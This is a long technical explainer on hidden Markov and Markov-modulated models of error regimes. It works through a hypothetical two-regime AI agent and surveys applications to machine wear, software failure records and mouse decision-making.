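The part before 0.95^k is the variance of the error probability across regimes. The factor 0.95, which is 1 − 0.01 − 0.04, measures how much of the link between present and future regimes remains after each step. Since 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … adds up to 19, the variance per step in a long run is

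0.01147 + 2 × 0.000369 × 19 = 0.0255,

about 2.2 times the binomial value. In shorter runs there are fewer distant pairs, so the ratio is 2.0 for 100 steps and only 1.2 for ten.

This matters when estimating an error rate from one long recording. In 10,000 consecutive steps, the agent makes 116 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 16. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 10.7, so a confidence interval based on it would be about a third too narrow. The 10,000 steps provide about as much information about the average error rate as 4,500 independent ones.

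The Poisson version has a simpler formula. If an analyst knew the whole path of the failure rate, the number of failures would have a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Since the path is also random, the total variance is

variance of the count = average count + variance of the accumulated hazard.

The second term can't be negative, so a randomly varying rate can only add to the variance of a Poisson process. Kingman, in *On doubly stochastic Poisson processes*, credits Cox with this observation but warns that such conditions are very far from sufficient to show that a process is doubly stochastic. Overdispersed error counts are therefore weak evidence for regimes. Tasks of unequal difficulty, for example, would also produce them.

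### Fast and slow switching

How much this matters depends on how quickly the regime changes. The table below multiplies both of the agent's switching probabilities by the same factor, which leaves its average error rate unchanged.

| Switching speed | Average length of a degraded spell | Chance of 100 clean steps | Variance of errors in 100 steps, relative to binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching within a run | Whole run | 0.656 | 4.2 |
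| One tenth of the original | 250 steps | 0.620 | 3.7 |
| Original example | 25 steps | 0.457 | 2.0 |
| Ten times the original | 2.5 steps | 0.323 | 1.06 |
| Twenty times the original | 1.25 steps | 0.311 | 1 |

At twenty times the original switching speed, the agent moves from normal to degraded with probability 0.2 and stays degraded with probability 0.2. Its next regime doesn't depend on its present one, so errors are independent and the regimes affect only the average error rate.

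In continuous time, switching can be arbitrarily fast, but the outcome is similar. Mandjes and Spreij multiply Q by a factor α and let α grow. The chance of survival approaches e^(−rt), where r is the average failure rate, and the Markov-modulated Poisson process approaches an ordinary Poisson process with rate r. They cite a proof that the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/α. In the discrete example, the gap from the independent case shrinks roughly in this proportion, from 0.146 to 0.011 when switching is ten times faster. They consider rapid switching unrealistic for the state of an economy, but think it may occur in high-frequency trading.

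When switching is very slow, each run effectively stays in one regime, so the population is a mix of normal runs and bad ones. After 100 steps, almost all the runs without an error are normal, so the hazard has fallen close to 0.002. The relative variance also keeps growing with run length, because a bad run stays bad.

Whether switching counts as fast depends on the error rates as well as on the length of the run. At each step in the degraded regime, the original agent has a 0.05 chance of an error and a 0.04 chance of recovery afterwards. These probabilities are so similar that neither limit is a good approximation over 100 steps. In a five-step run, however, there is little time to switch, and the chance of no errors is 0.946, almost the same as the 0.947 for an agent that never switches. It would be very hard to tell the two agents apart by testing them only on five-step tasks, although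 the chance of 100 steps without an error is 0.457 for the original agent and 0.656 for the one that never switches.

### What the model assumes

The most questionable assumption for an AI agent is probably that errors do not change the regime. The regime affects how often errors occur, but the Markov chain moves between regimes at the same rates whether or not an error has just occurred. Scrambled control, as Hollnagel describes it, would violate this assumption because errors add to the panic. So would an agent that deletes a file it needs and then struggles for the rest of the run.

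Statisticians can relax this assumption with a *Markovian arrival process*, in which an event can coincide with a change of state. It has one matrix for state changes without an event and another for events, with or without a state change. The Markov-modulated Poisson process is the special case in which the second matrix is diagonal, so the state stays the same when an event occurs. The broader model has more parameters to estimate, and it requires suitable data to distinguish errors that cause a bad spell from errors that only indicate one.

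Kim's model also assumes that trials are independent given the regimes. An agent that issues the same faulty command three times in a row would violate this assumption, even if its regime never changed. A fitted model might then wrongly classify a single repeated error as a short degraded spell.

The Markov model also simplifies sojourn times by assuming that the chance of recovery doesn't depend on how long a degraded spell has lasted. Zverkina (2020), in *About ergodicity and polynomial convergence rate of Generalized Markov modulated Poisson processes*, allows other sojourn-time distributions and lets each process affect the other, which also relaxes the assumption about errors. But the combined process may then never return to a point from which its future is independent of its past, so Zverkina needs more elaborate methods to show that it settles into a long-run distribution.

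Finally, the calculations for the two-regime agent treat its four probabilities as known and the same for every task. Real error rates would probably differ between a one-line bug fix and a month-long software project, and an analyst would have to estimate them from runs in which nobody recorded the regime.

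## How are regimes inferred when they cannot be observed?

In a *hidden Markov model*, a Markov chain moves between regimes that the analyst can't see. Each step produces an observation, such as an error or a correct result, with probabilities that depend on the current regime. The two-regime agent fits this description. The calculations so far used known regimes to find how the agent's errors would be spread, but an analyst usually has only the errors and must infer the regimes from them.

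The model has three parts. The *initial distribution* gives the probability of each regime at the first step. If the two-regime agent starts in its long-run mix, these probabilities are 0.8 for normal and 0.2 for degraded. The *transition matrix* holds the switching probabilities, 0.01 from normal to degraded and 0.04 back. The *observation probabilities* give the chance of an error in each regime, 0.002 in normal and 0.05 in degraded. Given the current regime, an observation doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier.

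### Updating after each step

The *forward recursion* keeps a running probability for each regime. After each step it applies Bayes's rule:

P(degraded, given the observation) = P(degraded) × P(observation, if degraded) / P(observation).

It then allows for a possible switch before the next step:

P(degraded at the next step) = 0.96 × P(degraded now) + 0.01 × P(normal now).

Suppose the agent makes an error at its first step. The probability of this was the average error rate, 0.0116, of which the degraded regime contributed 0.0100. The probability that the agent is degraded therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.0100/0.0116 = 0.862. Allowing for a possible switch before the second step, that probability becomes 0.96 × 0.862 + 0.01 × 0.138 = 0.829, so the forecast error rate for the second step is 0.829 × 0.05 + 0.171 × 0.002 = 0.042.

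| Record so far | Probability that the agent is degraded | Forecast error rate for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| One error | 0.86 | 0.042 |
| Two errors in a row | 0.99 | 0.048 |
| One error, then 11 correct steps | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| A long stretch without errors | 0.11 | 0.007 |

A single correct step is weak evidence that the agent is not degraded, because a degraded agent still gets 95% of steps right. After the error, it takes 11 correct steps to bring the probability that the agent is degraded below one half. However long the agent then works without another error, this probability never falls below about 0.11, which is the share of long error-free runs in which the agent is degraded.

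The recursion also gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record under the model. To get it, the analyst multiplies the forecast probabilities of the outcomes observed at each step. For two errors in a row, this is 0.0116 × 0.0418 = 0.000485. Adding up the probabilities of the record under every possible sequence of regimes would give the same answer, but a record of 100 steps has about 10^30 such sequences, while the recursion needs only a few hundred multiplications. *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models* (McClintock, Langrock and colleagues, 2020) calls this calculation the forward algorithm.

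### Looking back over a finished record

Once a run is over, later steps can help to classify earlier ones. At each step, *forward-backward smoothing* multiplies each regime's forward probability by the probability of the later observations given that regime, then rescales the products to sum to one. A second recursion, which runs backward from the end of the record, computes the probabilities of the later observations.

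In a trajectory with one error and 100 correct steps on either side of it, the forward probability of the degraded regime at the error is 0.76. The smoothed probability is 0.60, because the correct steps that follow make a degraded spell less plausible.

The *Viterbi algorithm* instead finds the most probable complete sequence of regimes. For each regime at each step, it keeps only the most probable path ending there and records the previous regime on that path. At the last step, it picks the regime whose path is most probable and traces the recorded regimes back to the start. *hmmTMB* (2022), which describes software for hidden Markov models with covariates, calls this global decoding and the smoothed probabilities local decoding.

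The two methods can disagree. In the record with a single error, the Viterbi path is normal throughout, although the agent was probably degraded when it made the error. The all-normal path is 98 times as probable as the best path with a degraded spell. But a spell could have begun and ended at many different steps, and together these paths are more probable than the all-normal one. In the middle of a long record, the Viterbi path for this agent includes a degraded spell only if at least three errors occur close together. If there are only three, they must fall within 25 steps.

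Only about 17% of the agent's degraded spells contain three or more errors, so the Viterbi path would miss most degraded spells. Smoothing does better, but about 43% of degraded spells contain no errors, and a record of errors could not show when those happened. An analyst who needs to locate individual spells also has to record other signs of the regime.

### Estimating the probabilities

So far the four probabilities have been known. To estimate them, an analyst can use *expectation-maximisation*, which Leonard Baum and colleagues worked out for hidden Markov models in 1970. It starts from a guess, calculates the smoothed probabilities, and uses them as fractional counts. The error in the example above counts as 0.60 of an error in the degraded regime and 0.40 in the normal one. The new estimates are then simple ratios:

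error rate in a regime = expected errors in the regime / expected steps in the regime

switching probability = expected moves from one regime to the other / expected steps in the first regime.

The analyst uses these estimates to recalculate the smoothed probabilities and repeats the cycle until the values converge. The likelihood never falls from one cycle to the next.

Bayesian analysts start with a prior distribution for the probabilities and combine it with the data to get a posterior distribution. A common method is the *Gibbs sampler*, which alternates between two random draws. It first draws values for the probabilities, using counts from a complete sequence of regimes. If the agent was normal for 8,000 steps and became degraded after 80 of them, the sampler draws the probability of switching from normal to degraded from a beta distribution with a mean of about 0.01 and a standard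 deviation of about 0.001. It then uses the new values to draw a new sequence of regimes. It starts with the last step, using the forward probability, and works backwards, drawing each regime given the one after it.

The early draws depend on the starting guess, so analysts discard them. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016), a survey for economists, proposes dropping about the first million draws and keeping the next million. The retained draws show how uncertain the parameters are and how much that uncertainty affects the inferred regimes. *An Introduction to Animal Movement Modeling with Hidden Markov Models using Stan* (2018) includes code that computes a separate Viterbi path and set of regime probabilities for each draw.

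### Hamilton's regime-switching regression

Economists developed a version for continuous data. Song and Woźniak (2021), in *Markov Switching*, trace the method to a 1973 paper by Goldfeld and Quandt and to Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*. In a simple regime-switching regression, the observation y at time t is

y_t = a_s + b_s x_t + noise,

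where x is a covariate, meaning a measured condition that may affect the outcome, and s is the current regime. The intercept, the slope and the spread of the noise can all differ between regimes. The forward recursion works as before, with the density of y_t in each regime in place of the probability of an error.

The 1989 model described the quarterly growth of US output. Its covariates were the growth rates of the previous four quarters, each measured from the average for the regime at that time:

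y_t − m(s_t) = φ_1 × (y_(t−1) − m(s_(t−1))) + … + φ_4 × (y_(t−4) − m(s_(t−4))) + noise.

Growth in a quarter therefore depends on the regime in that quarter and in each of the four before it. Treating each combination of these five regimes as one state makes this an ordinary hidden Markov model with 32 states.

Hamilton estimated average growth of −0.36% per quarter in one regime and 1.16% in the other. The probabilities of staying in each regime for another quarter were 0.755 and 0.905, so the low-growth regime lasted about four quarters on average and the high-growth regime about ten and a half. The two regimes look like recessions and expansions, although Hamilton did not give the model recession dates.

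In his 2016 survey, Hamilton compares a simpler version of the model, which omits the earlier growth rates, with the official recession dates. In quarters officially classed as expansions, growth averaged 4.5% a year, and the next quarter was also an expansion 95% of the time. Fitting the model to output data alone gave very similar figures. Hamilton also reports that the model has tracked the official dates well in real time, using only the data available one quarter later. Few applications have an independent record of the regimes to check against.

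Extra observations can help with discrete data too. Suppose the two-regime agent repeated an earlier command in 30% of its degraded steps and 3% of its normal ones. After a long stretch without errors, one repeated command would raise the probability of the degraded regime from 0.11 to 0.54, even if that step was correct. This calculation assumes that errors and repeats are independent within a regime. If repeating a command often caused the error, the analyst would be counting the same evidence twice.

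### Fitting the model to event times

Many records list only the times when something went wrong. A Markov-modulated Poisson process can model these records as a hidden Markov model in continuous time, with a forward recursion that moves from one event to the next. The recursion uses the same factors as the likelihood in the previous section, exp((Q − L)x) for a quiet period of length x and L for an event, and rescales the regime probabilities after each event. The analyst doesn't have to divide time into steps, whose length can affect the results.

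Avanzi, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling and understanding count processes through a Markov-modulated non-homogeneous Poisson process framework*, used expectation-maximisation to fit such a model to motor insurance claims, with well over half a million data points. With records this long, the likelihood is a product of so many numbers below one that it becomes smaller than the smallest number a computer ordinarily stores, about 10^−308. The two-regime agent would reach that point within 20,000 steps. Rescaling the probabilities as the recursion proceeds, and adding up the logarithms of the scaling factors, avoids this problem.

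Avanzi and colleagues also separate known causes from hidden ones. They write the rate of claims as

rate at time t = rate in the current regime × known exposure at time t.

An insurer with twice as many policies should expect twice as many claims. Without an exposure factor to account for this, growth in the number of policies could look like a move into a worse regime. In a log of an AI agent's errors, the number of runs in progress could serve as the exposure.

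### Longer memory and changing conditions

In a basic hidden Markov model, the most likely length of a degraded spell is a single step. A *hidden semi-Markov model*, like the semi-Markov models of wear, gives each regime its own distribution of sojourn times. For example, a negative binomial distribution takes two parameters per regime and can make medium-length spells the most common. The calculations are much slower than in the basic model. An alternative is to approximate each regime with several states that have the same observation probabilities and let the component pass through them.

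Another extension lets the switching probabilities depend on covariates. A logistic formula keeps them between 0 and 1:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × covariate.

If b is 0.69, each extra unit of the covariate doubles the odds of switching. For example, if an agent has a 0.01 probability per step of becoming degraded when the covariate is zero, the probability is just under 0.02 when the covariate is one. The covariate could be the number of hours a machine has run or the amount of text in a language model's context.

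Both extensions need more parameters, and the count grows quickly with the number of regimes. The counts below assume that each step is recorded only as correct or as an error, and that runs start in the long-run mix of regimes.

| Model | Two regimes | Three regimes | Four regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic hidden Markov model | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Negative binomial sojourn times | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| One covariate on every switching probability | 6 | 15 | 28 |

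A sojourn-time distribution with no fixed shape needs far more parameters, 49 for each regime if spells can last up to 50 steps. The data may contain little information about these parameters, because an analyst learns about spell lengths only from completed spells, and the two-regime agent begins a degraded spell about once every 125 steps.

### When the data determine the model

A parameter is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The model of the two-regime agent has four unknowns. Records of only two consecutive steps would not be enough to determine them, because they give just two numbers, the error rate and the chance of two errors in a row. Records of three consecutive steps also give the chance that the first and third are both errors and the chance that all three are, which brings the total to four numbers, as many as there are unknowns.

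The covariance between errors at neighbouring steps is 0.000350, and between errors two steps apart it is 0.000333. Their ratio is 0.95, so the two switching probabilities add up to 0.05. The average error rate, the size of the covariance and the chance of three errors in a row then determine the individual switching probabilities and error rates.

Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove a general result of this kind. Three consecutive observations are enough under these conditions:

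- The chain is in its long-run mix and the analyst knows the number of regimes.
- The transition matrix has full rank, so none of its rows is a weighted sum of the others.
- The observation distributions are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others either.

The distributions don't need a particular shape, such as a bell curve. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) notes that at least three observations are also necessary.

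With two regimes, full rank means that the next regime depends on the present one, and linear independence means that the error rates differ. The agent that switches at twenty times the original speed does not meet the first condition, and its errors are independent from step to step. When errors are independent in this way, infinitely many combinations of regimes would produce the same record, so an analyst could not recover the regimes from the errors.

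The theorem doesn't cover three regimes if the analyst records only whether each step was an error. Each distribution then has just two entries, and three such distributions can't be linearly independent. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cover this case with a weaker kind of identifiability. They show that 2k + 1 consecutive observations are enough if

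C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r,

where r is the number of regimes, κ is the number of possible observations, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. For errors and correct steps, κ is 2, and the formula requires 2r − 1 observations: three for two regimes and five for three. If the analyst distinguished two kinds of error, κ would be 3, and three observations would be enough for three regimes.

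Their result is *generic*, meaning that it can fail only for a set of parameter values with zero volume in the parameter space. For example, it can fail when two regimes have equal error rates. An analyst is very unlikely to encounter an exact exception, but parameters close to an exception can still be very hard to estimate.

A proof of identifiability also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how much data is enough in practice. The two-regime agent makes three errors in a row only about once in every 43,000 steps. A likelihood based on whole trajectories also uses links between more distant steps, so it needs less data than the three-step argument suggests.

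### Local maxima and interchangeable labels

Even when one set of parameters fits best, expectation-maximisation may not find it, because it climbs from its starting guess to the nearest peak of the likelihood and there may be a higher peak elsewhere. The usual remedy is to run it from many random starting guesses and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

The best-fitting likelihood peak isn't always the most sensible one. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, refitted the 1989 model to revised output data for the same years. One peak had nearly the same estimates as before, but two others fitted better. In these, output fell by 1.6% or 2.1% per quarter in the low-growth regime, which rarely lasted more than one quarter, so the regime described a few very bad quarters rather than ordinary recessions. When Boldin extended the data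 by two years, to 1986, the peak that resembled recessions disappeared. A model with three regimes was more stable. Refitting to a longer or shorter record is a useful check.

When observations are continuous and each regime has its own spread, the likelihood can grow without limit, because a regime can center on a single observation while its spread approaches zero. Analysts ignore such solutions or set a minimum spread. This problem doesn't arise when each step is recorded only as correct or as an error, because the likelihood is then a probability and can't exceed one.

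The regime labels are also arbitrary. Swapping the labels of the normal and degraded regimes leaves the likelihood unchanged. Three regimes have six equivalent labellings, and four have 24. This does no harm in maximum likelihood estimation, because the analyst can name the regimes afterwards. A Gibbs sampler, however, may swap the labels partway through. If it spent half its time in each labelling, the average error rate would be 0.026 for both regimes of the two-regime agent. A common remedy is to define regime 1 as the one with the lower error rate.

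### How many regimes?

The theorems above assume that the number of regimes is known, but an analyst usually has to choose it. The likelihood alone isn't enough to choose it, because adding a regime never makes the best fit worse. The standard likelihood-ratio test isn't valid either. If there is really only one regime, the switching probabilities have no effect on the data, so their estimates don't converge to any value and the usual reference distribution for the test is wrong.

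Analysts often use an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter, and choose the model with the lowest value. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log T,

where L is the maximum likelihood, p the number of parameters and T the number of observations. A third regime adds five parameters to the model for the two-regime agent. To justify it, the log-likelihood has to rise by more than 5 according to AIC. According to BIC, with 5,000 steps, it has to rise by more than 21.

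These criteria work well when the rest of the model is right. In the simulations of *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number of* (2023), with three true regimes and 500 observations, AIC gave the correct number in 93% of cases and BIC in 96%. But with 250 observations, BIC gave only two regimes about half the time.

Real data rarely match the model so closely. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated the distances an animal moves between observations. The animal always had two states, slow and fast. In seven scenarios, the data also had a feature that the fitted models left out. For each scenario, they generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations and fitted models with two to five states, using 150 random starts per model.

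| Feature missing from the fitted model | Two states chosen by AIC | Two states chosen by BIC | Two states chosen by ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Outliers in 0.5% of observations | 0% | 30% | 58% |
| A heavy tail in the fast state | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Switching that depends on the time of day | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Differences between individual animals | 3% | 79% | 96% |
| Semi-Markov sojourn times | 0% | 0% | 100% |
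| Switching that depends on the last two states | 0% | 2% | 92% |
| Correlation between steps within a state | 0% | 5% | 100% |

With semi-Markov sojourn times, BIC favoured three states in every data set, because the extra state let the model approximate a distribution of sojourn times that two states couldn't produce. Outliers or individual differences can also lead to an extra state, since adding one is a flexible way to improve the fit. If an analyst finds three regimes in an agent's record, there might therefore be only two, with the third accounting for a mixture of tasks.

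The third criterion, the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), is like BIC but uses the joint likelihood of the observations and the Viterbi path. It did best here because the two states were easy to tell apart. When states overlap, it tends to select too few. In the 2023 simulations, it selected two regimes every time the true number was three. The two-regime agent's regimes overlap almost completely because most steps are correct in both, so ICL would probably miss the degraded regime.

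Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion can reliably choose the number of states. They recommend deciding in advance which numbers are plausible, fitting a model with each, and looking at what each added state represents. They then check the residuals, the differences between the data and the model's forecasts, to see what the smaller models miss. They use the formal criteria only as a guide, and recommend reporting both models if two seem equally reasonable. For the hourly movements of a muskox, the five-state model had the best AIC and BIC, but two of its states involved hardly any movement and may have differed only in the measurement error of the GPS collar.

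The harm done by an unnecessary state also depends on the model's purpose. In a forecasting model, the extra state may do little harm and can even improve the forecast by correcting for a poor fit elsewhere. It is a more serious mistake if someone plans to treat each state as a real condition with its own cause and remedy.

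## What have hidden-regime models found in machines, software and animals?

Fitting a hidden Markov model always produces states, whether or not the machine or animal has distinct conditions. To check whether a state is real, an analyst needs evidence not used in the fit, such as an inspection of a worn part, a log of software updates or the time an animal took to respond.

### Health states of machines

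In machines, the hidden state is usually a level of wear, and the observation is a sensor reading instead of an error. Baysse, Bihannic and colleagues studied equipment from Thales Optronics whose cooling system can degrade before it fails. The equipment's cool-down time is a noisy measure of the cooling system's state. They used a hidden Markov model to calculate the probability that a unit is degraded from all its cool-down times so far, so that the company could repair the unit before it failed.

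Sensor readings like this can reveal a regime much faster than a record of errors. Suppose a healthy unit takes five minutes to cool down on average and a degraded one takes six, both with a standard deviation of half a minute. A six-minute reading is 7.4 times as likely from a degraded unit as from a healthy one. Two such readings would raise the probability of degradation from 20% to 93%, if the unit didn't change state between them. By contrast, a correct step from the two-regime agent is only 1.05 times as likely in the normal regime as in the degraded one.

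Baysse and colleagues tried their method on simulated data before applying it to real equipment. Analysts know the true states in simulated data, so they can use it to test the calculations. An engineer still has to take some of the suspect units apart to confirm that a long cool-down time means a worn cooling system, because a simulation can't show that.

Engineers have also fitted hidden Markov and semi-Markov models to NASA's public bearing data, with several health states between new and failed. They use the current state to predict how much longer a bearing will last. An accurate prediction supports the model as a whole, but it is weak evidence that any one intermediate state matches the bearing's physical condition. The label "slightly worn" only describes a pattern in the sensor signal unless somebody stops the test and inspects the bearing.

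### A single change in a software failure record

Software doesn't wear out, but its failure rate changes as programmers fix faults and sometimes introduce new ones. *A Markov Modulated Poisson Model for Software Reliability* (Landon, Özekici and Soyer, 2009) analyses a well-known record of 136 failures over 90,000 units of time. In the model, the hidden state is the condition of the software during debugging, which is hidden because nobody can be sure what effect a fix has had.

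They preferred a two-state model to models with other numbers of states. The program probably changed state at about the 79th failure. The probability that it was in the second state rose from 16% at the 74th failure to 76% at the 79th and over 99% at the 83rd. The failure times they list give the approximate failure rates before and after the change.

| Part of the record | Failures | Length, thousand units | Failures per thousand units |
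|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 78th failure | 78 | 18.7 | 4.2 |
| After the 78th failure | 58 | 71.3 | 0.8 |

Landon and colleagues give the expected time to the next failure as 0.83 thousand units in the first state and 4.15 thousand in the second. These can't be right, because the average gaps between failures in the record are 0.24 and 1.23 thousand units. The paper probably printed failure rates as times by mistake, since 0.83 is close to the second state's failure rate and 4.15 is close to the first's.

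Two rates clearly fit better than one. The log-likelihood is about 43 higher with a change after the 78th failure than with a constant rate, and under BIC a gain of about 7 would be enough to justify three extra parameters. But a constant rate is a weak baseline for a program that people are debugging. A more natural comparison is a rate that falls gradually as faults disappear, which Landon and colleagues did not test.

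The program also never left the second state, so the data contain one lasting improvement, which an analyst could describe equally well as a single change point. The data contain almost no information about how often software gets worse again, which someone would need to know about an agent that moves in and out of a degraded regime.

Durand and Gaudoin (2005), in *Software Reliability Modelling and Prediction with Hidden Markov Chain*, had earlier used a discrete-time model and chosen the number of states by BIC. They found periods of steady reliability during debugging, and argued that the boundaries between these periods can identify major corrections or new versions. Their forecasts did well on average against the usual models, especially when reliability did not improve steadily. Researchers could check such boundaries against a project's log of fixes and releases, which programmers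 write without reference to the fitted states.

### Why software failures cluster

Even a program whose code never changes can fail in bursts. The inputs that trigger a fault often form a connected region of all possible inputs. Suppose a control program mishandles temperatures between 80 and 82 degrees. Once a slowly changing temperature enters that range, the program will fail many times in a row.

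Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, point out that successive inputs to control systems are correlated for physical reasons. In other programs, users tend to make similar requests close together. A run can also leave the program in a bad internal state for the next run.

Their model has two probabilities: a, the chance that a run fails after a successful run, and b, the chance that it fails after a failed one. The overall failure probability is

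θ = a / (1 + a − b).

If b is larger than a, failures cluster. An analyst who assumed that every run fails with probability a would overestimate the average number of runs between failures.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, looked for clustering in the tests of three programs: Indent, which formats C code; GCC, a compiler; and Space, an interpreter from a large aerospace application. They used two versions of Space, one with a single fault and one with five.

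| Program | Tests | Failures | Best description of the results in their original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indent | 152 | 27 | Depends on the previous result |
| GCC | 2,424 | 158 | Depends on the previous three results |
| Space, one fault | 13,555 | 709 | Independent |
| Space, five faults | 13,555 | 2,369 | None of the models they tested |

Indent failed 41% of tests that followed a failure and 13% of those that followed a success. The formula gives an overall failure probability of 18%, or one failure every 5.6 tests, compared with one every 7.7 if each test had a 13% chance of failing. For GCC, the chance of failure was 68% after three failures in a row and 4% after three successes in a row.

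Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill then ran each set of tests in 30 random orders. Every test gave the same result as before, but neighbouring results no longer showed any dependence. The programs therefore hadn't carried over anything that affected the results from one test to the next. The clusters in Indent and GCC probably arose because developers had put similar tests next to each other. In the five-fault version of Space, the first 10,000 tests had random inputs and gave independent results. The long unbroken runs of failures came from 3,555 tests that other researchers had added to exercise particular parts of the code.

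A hidden Markov model fitted to GCC's test results in their original order would probably have found a regime of frequent failures. That regime would reflect how developers arranged the tests rather than the condition of the compiler. An analyst can distinguish the two by shuffling the tests, but only if they control the order of the inputs.

### Engaged and biased mice

The closest precedent for an agent with distinct error rates comes from neuroscience. Animals in experiments sometimes make errors even when the right answer is easy to see, and neuroscientists call these errors *lapses*. In the standard model, the animal ignores the evidence with a fixed probability on each trial, independently of other trials.

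*Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption on 37 trained mice. On each trial, a striped pattern of varying contrast appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to indicate the side, earning water if it was correct. Ashwood and colleagues used the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side, and had at least 3,000 trials for each mouse.

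They combined a hidden Markov model with a logistic regression for each state:

P(mouse chooses right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = w_1 × stimulus + w_2 + w_3 × previous choice + w_4 × previous stimulus side.

The stimulus is positive when the pattern is on the right and negative when it is on the left. The four weights differ between states. A large w_1 means the mouse follows the stimulus, and a large w_2, positive or negative, means it favours one side whatever it sees.

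The chosen model has three states. In the engaged state, the mouse relied mostly on the stimulus. In the other two, it favored one side, left in one state and right in the other. The table gives the shares and accuracies for one example mouse, and the typical length of a spell across all 37 mice.

| State | Share of trials, example mouse | Accuracy, example mouse | Median expected spell, all mice |
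|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 69% | 90% | 24 trials |
| Biased left | 15% | 60% | 13 trials |
| Biased right | 16% | 58% | 12 trials |

The two biased states together account for 31% of this mouse's trials and about 65% of its errors. Its accuracy was therefore much higher than its overall 80% for long stretches. In the standard model with a lapse rate of 20%, a run of lapses would last only 1.25 trials on average. At least one switch occurred in 83% of the 2,017 sessions, so the states were not just good and bad days.

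Ashwood and colleagues tested the fitted models on 900 held-out trials from the example mouse. The three-state model beat the standard lapse model by 0.09 bits per trial, which means it gave the mouse's actual choice a probability only about 6% higher on a typical trial. Compounded over 900 trials, that advantage made the full set of choices about 10^24 times as likely under the three-state model. Across all 37 mice, the three-state model predicted choices with 2.8% higher accuracy on average than the lapse model, and it did better for every mouse.

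The three-state model doesn't fit the mice's behavior perfectly. The mice made the same choice more than five times in a row on 6,111 occasions. Only 15 of 100 simulations from the model contained that many long runs, although none from the lapse models did. The number of states is also partly a matter of judgment. Predictions kept improving slightly with four or five states, and the fourth mainly split the engaged state into two versions with slightly different biases. Ashwood and colleagues kept three states because they were simpler to interpret.

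Mice in a second experiment had to judge whether a light flashed faster or slower than 12 times a second. For these mice, Ashwood and colleagues preferred a model with four states. Accuracy was 92% in the engaged state and 67% and 77% in the two biased states. In the fourth state, the mouse tended to repeat any choice that had just earned a reward. These mice usually began a session in a biased state and became engaged later, whereas most mice in the first experiment were probably engaged from the first trial. Mice could therefore show a falling error rate in one experiment and a flat one in the other because their sessions began in different states.

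The method also improved predictions for 24 of 27 people who compared moving dots, but the gain was much smaller, at 0.013 bits per trial with a two-state model. People followed the evidence fairly well in both states, and the main difference was which answer they favoured. A hidden Markov model can therefore find persistent states that differ more in the kind of error than in the number of errors.

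### Evidence from outside the choices

Ashwood and colleagues compared the states on response times and missed trials, neither of which they had used to fit the model. In the first experiment, the distribution of response times differed between the engaged and biased states for all 37 mice, and the slowest responses came from the biased states. With thousands of trials per mouse, a statistical test can detect even a small difference, so the slow responses are more persuasive than the difference in distributions. In the second experiment, mice failed to answer in time on 21% of trials on average, and these failures were only 3.2% more common outside the engaged state.

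They also considered whether the biased states were left over from training. After the first 90 trials of a session, most of these mice saw blocks in which the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, which could have taught them to favour a side. Four mice that had never seen such blocks had similar states and spell lengths.

In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, mice again switched between several performance states, and their arousal and spontaneous movements helped to predict the changes. The mice could run on a wheel and had long pauses between trials, so they ranged from drowsy to highly aroused. These physical signs support the existence of the states more strongly than response times alone, because researchers can measure arousal without looking at the animals' answers.

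Another check is to change the model. *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, a study of rats, replaced the logistic regression with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up to a threshold that triggers a choice. For every rat, the inferred states matched those from the regression method better than chance. The states therefore don't depend entirely on one formula for choices. But both models assume a small number of distinct states, so their agreement can't show that the states are distinct.

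### Jumps or gradual drift

An animal's engagement could plausibly be either discrete or continuous. If it rises and falls gradually, a hidden Markov model would divide a continuous scale into separate states. *How to build your latent Markov model* (Mews, 2024) gives clear examples of both kinds of hidden variable: an animal is either alive or dead, while the volatility of a financial market can change gradually.

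Ashwood and colleagues compared their three-state hidden Markov model with PsyTrack, which uses the same regression but lets the weights drift by small random steps from trial to trial. The three-state model predicted held-out choices substantially better for all 37 mice. In simulations, the hidden Markov model did better on data generated with discrete states, and the two models did about equally well on data generated with gradually drifting weights. The clear win for discrete states on real mice therefore counts against gradual drift of the simulated kind, which would have produced something close to a tie.

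However, this tests only one kind of drift. Some neuroscientists explain lapses without any switching between states. They propose that an animal wrongly believes the better side keeps changing, so its preference rises and fades continuously, shifting a little after each reward or disappointment. When several recent outcomes have pushed the preference in the same direction, it can outweigh even strong evidence, and the resulting errors look like lapses. Ashwood and colleagues included the previous choice and stimulus in their regression, but not a longer history, so a preference that built up over many trials could still appear as a biased state.

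*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* analyses data from 123 mice in a task where the pattern could be more likely to appear on one side than the other. The preferred model has two engaged states and two biased ones, and the chance of a switch depends on recent choices, stimuli and rewards. It predicted held-out data better than a model with fixed switching probabilities.

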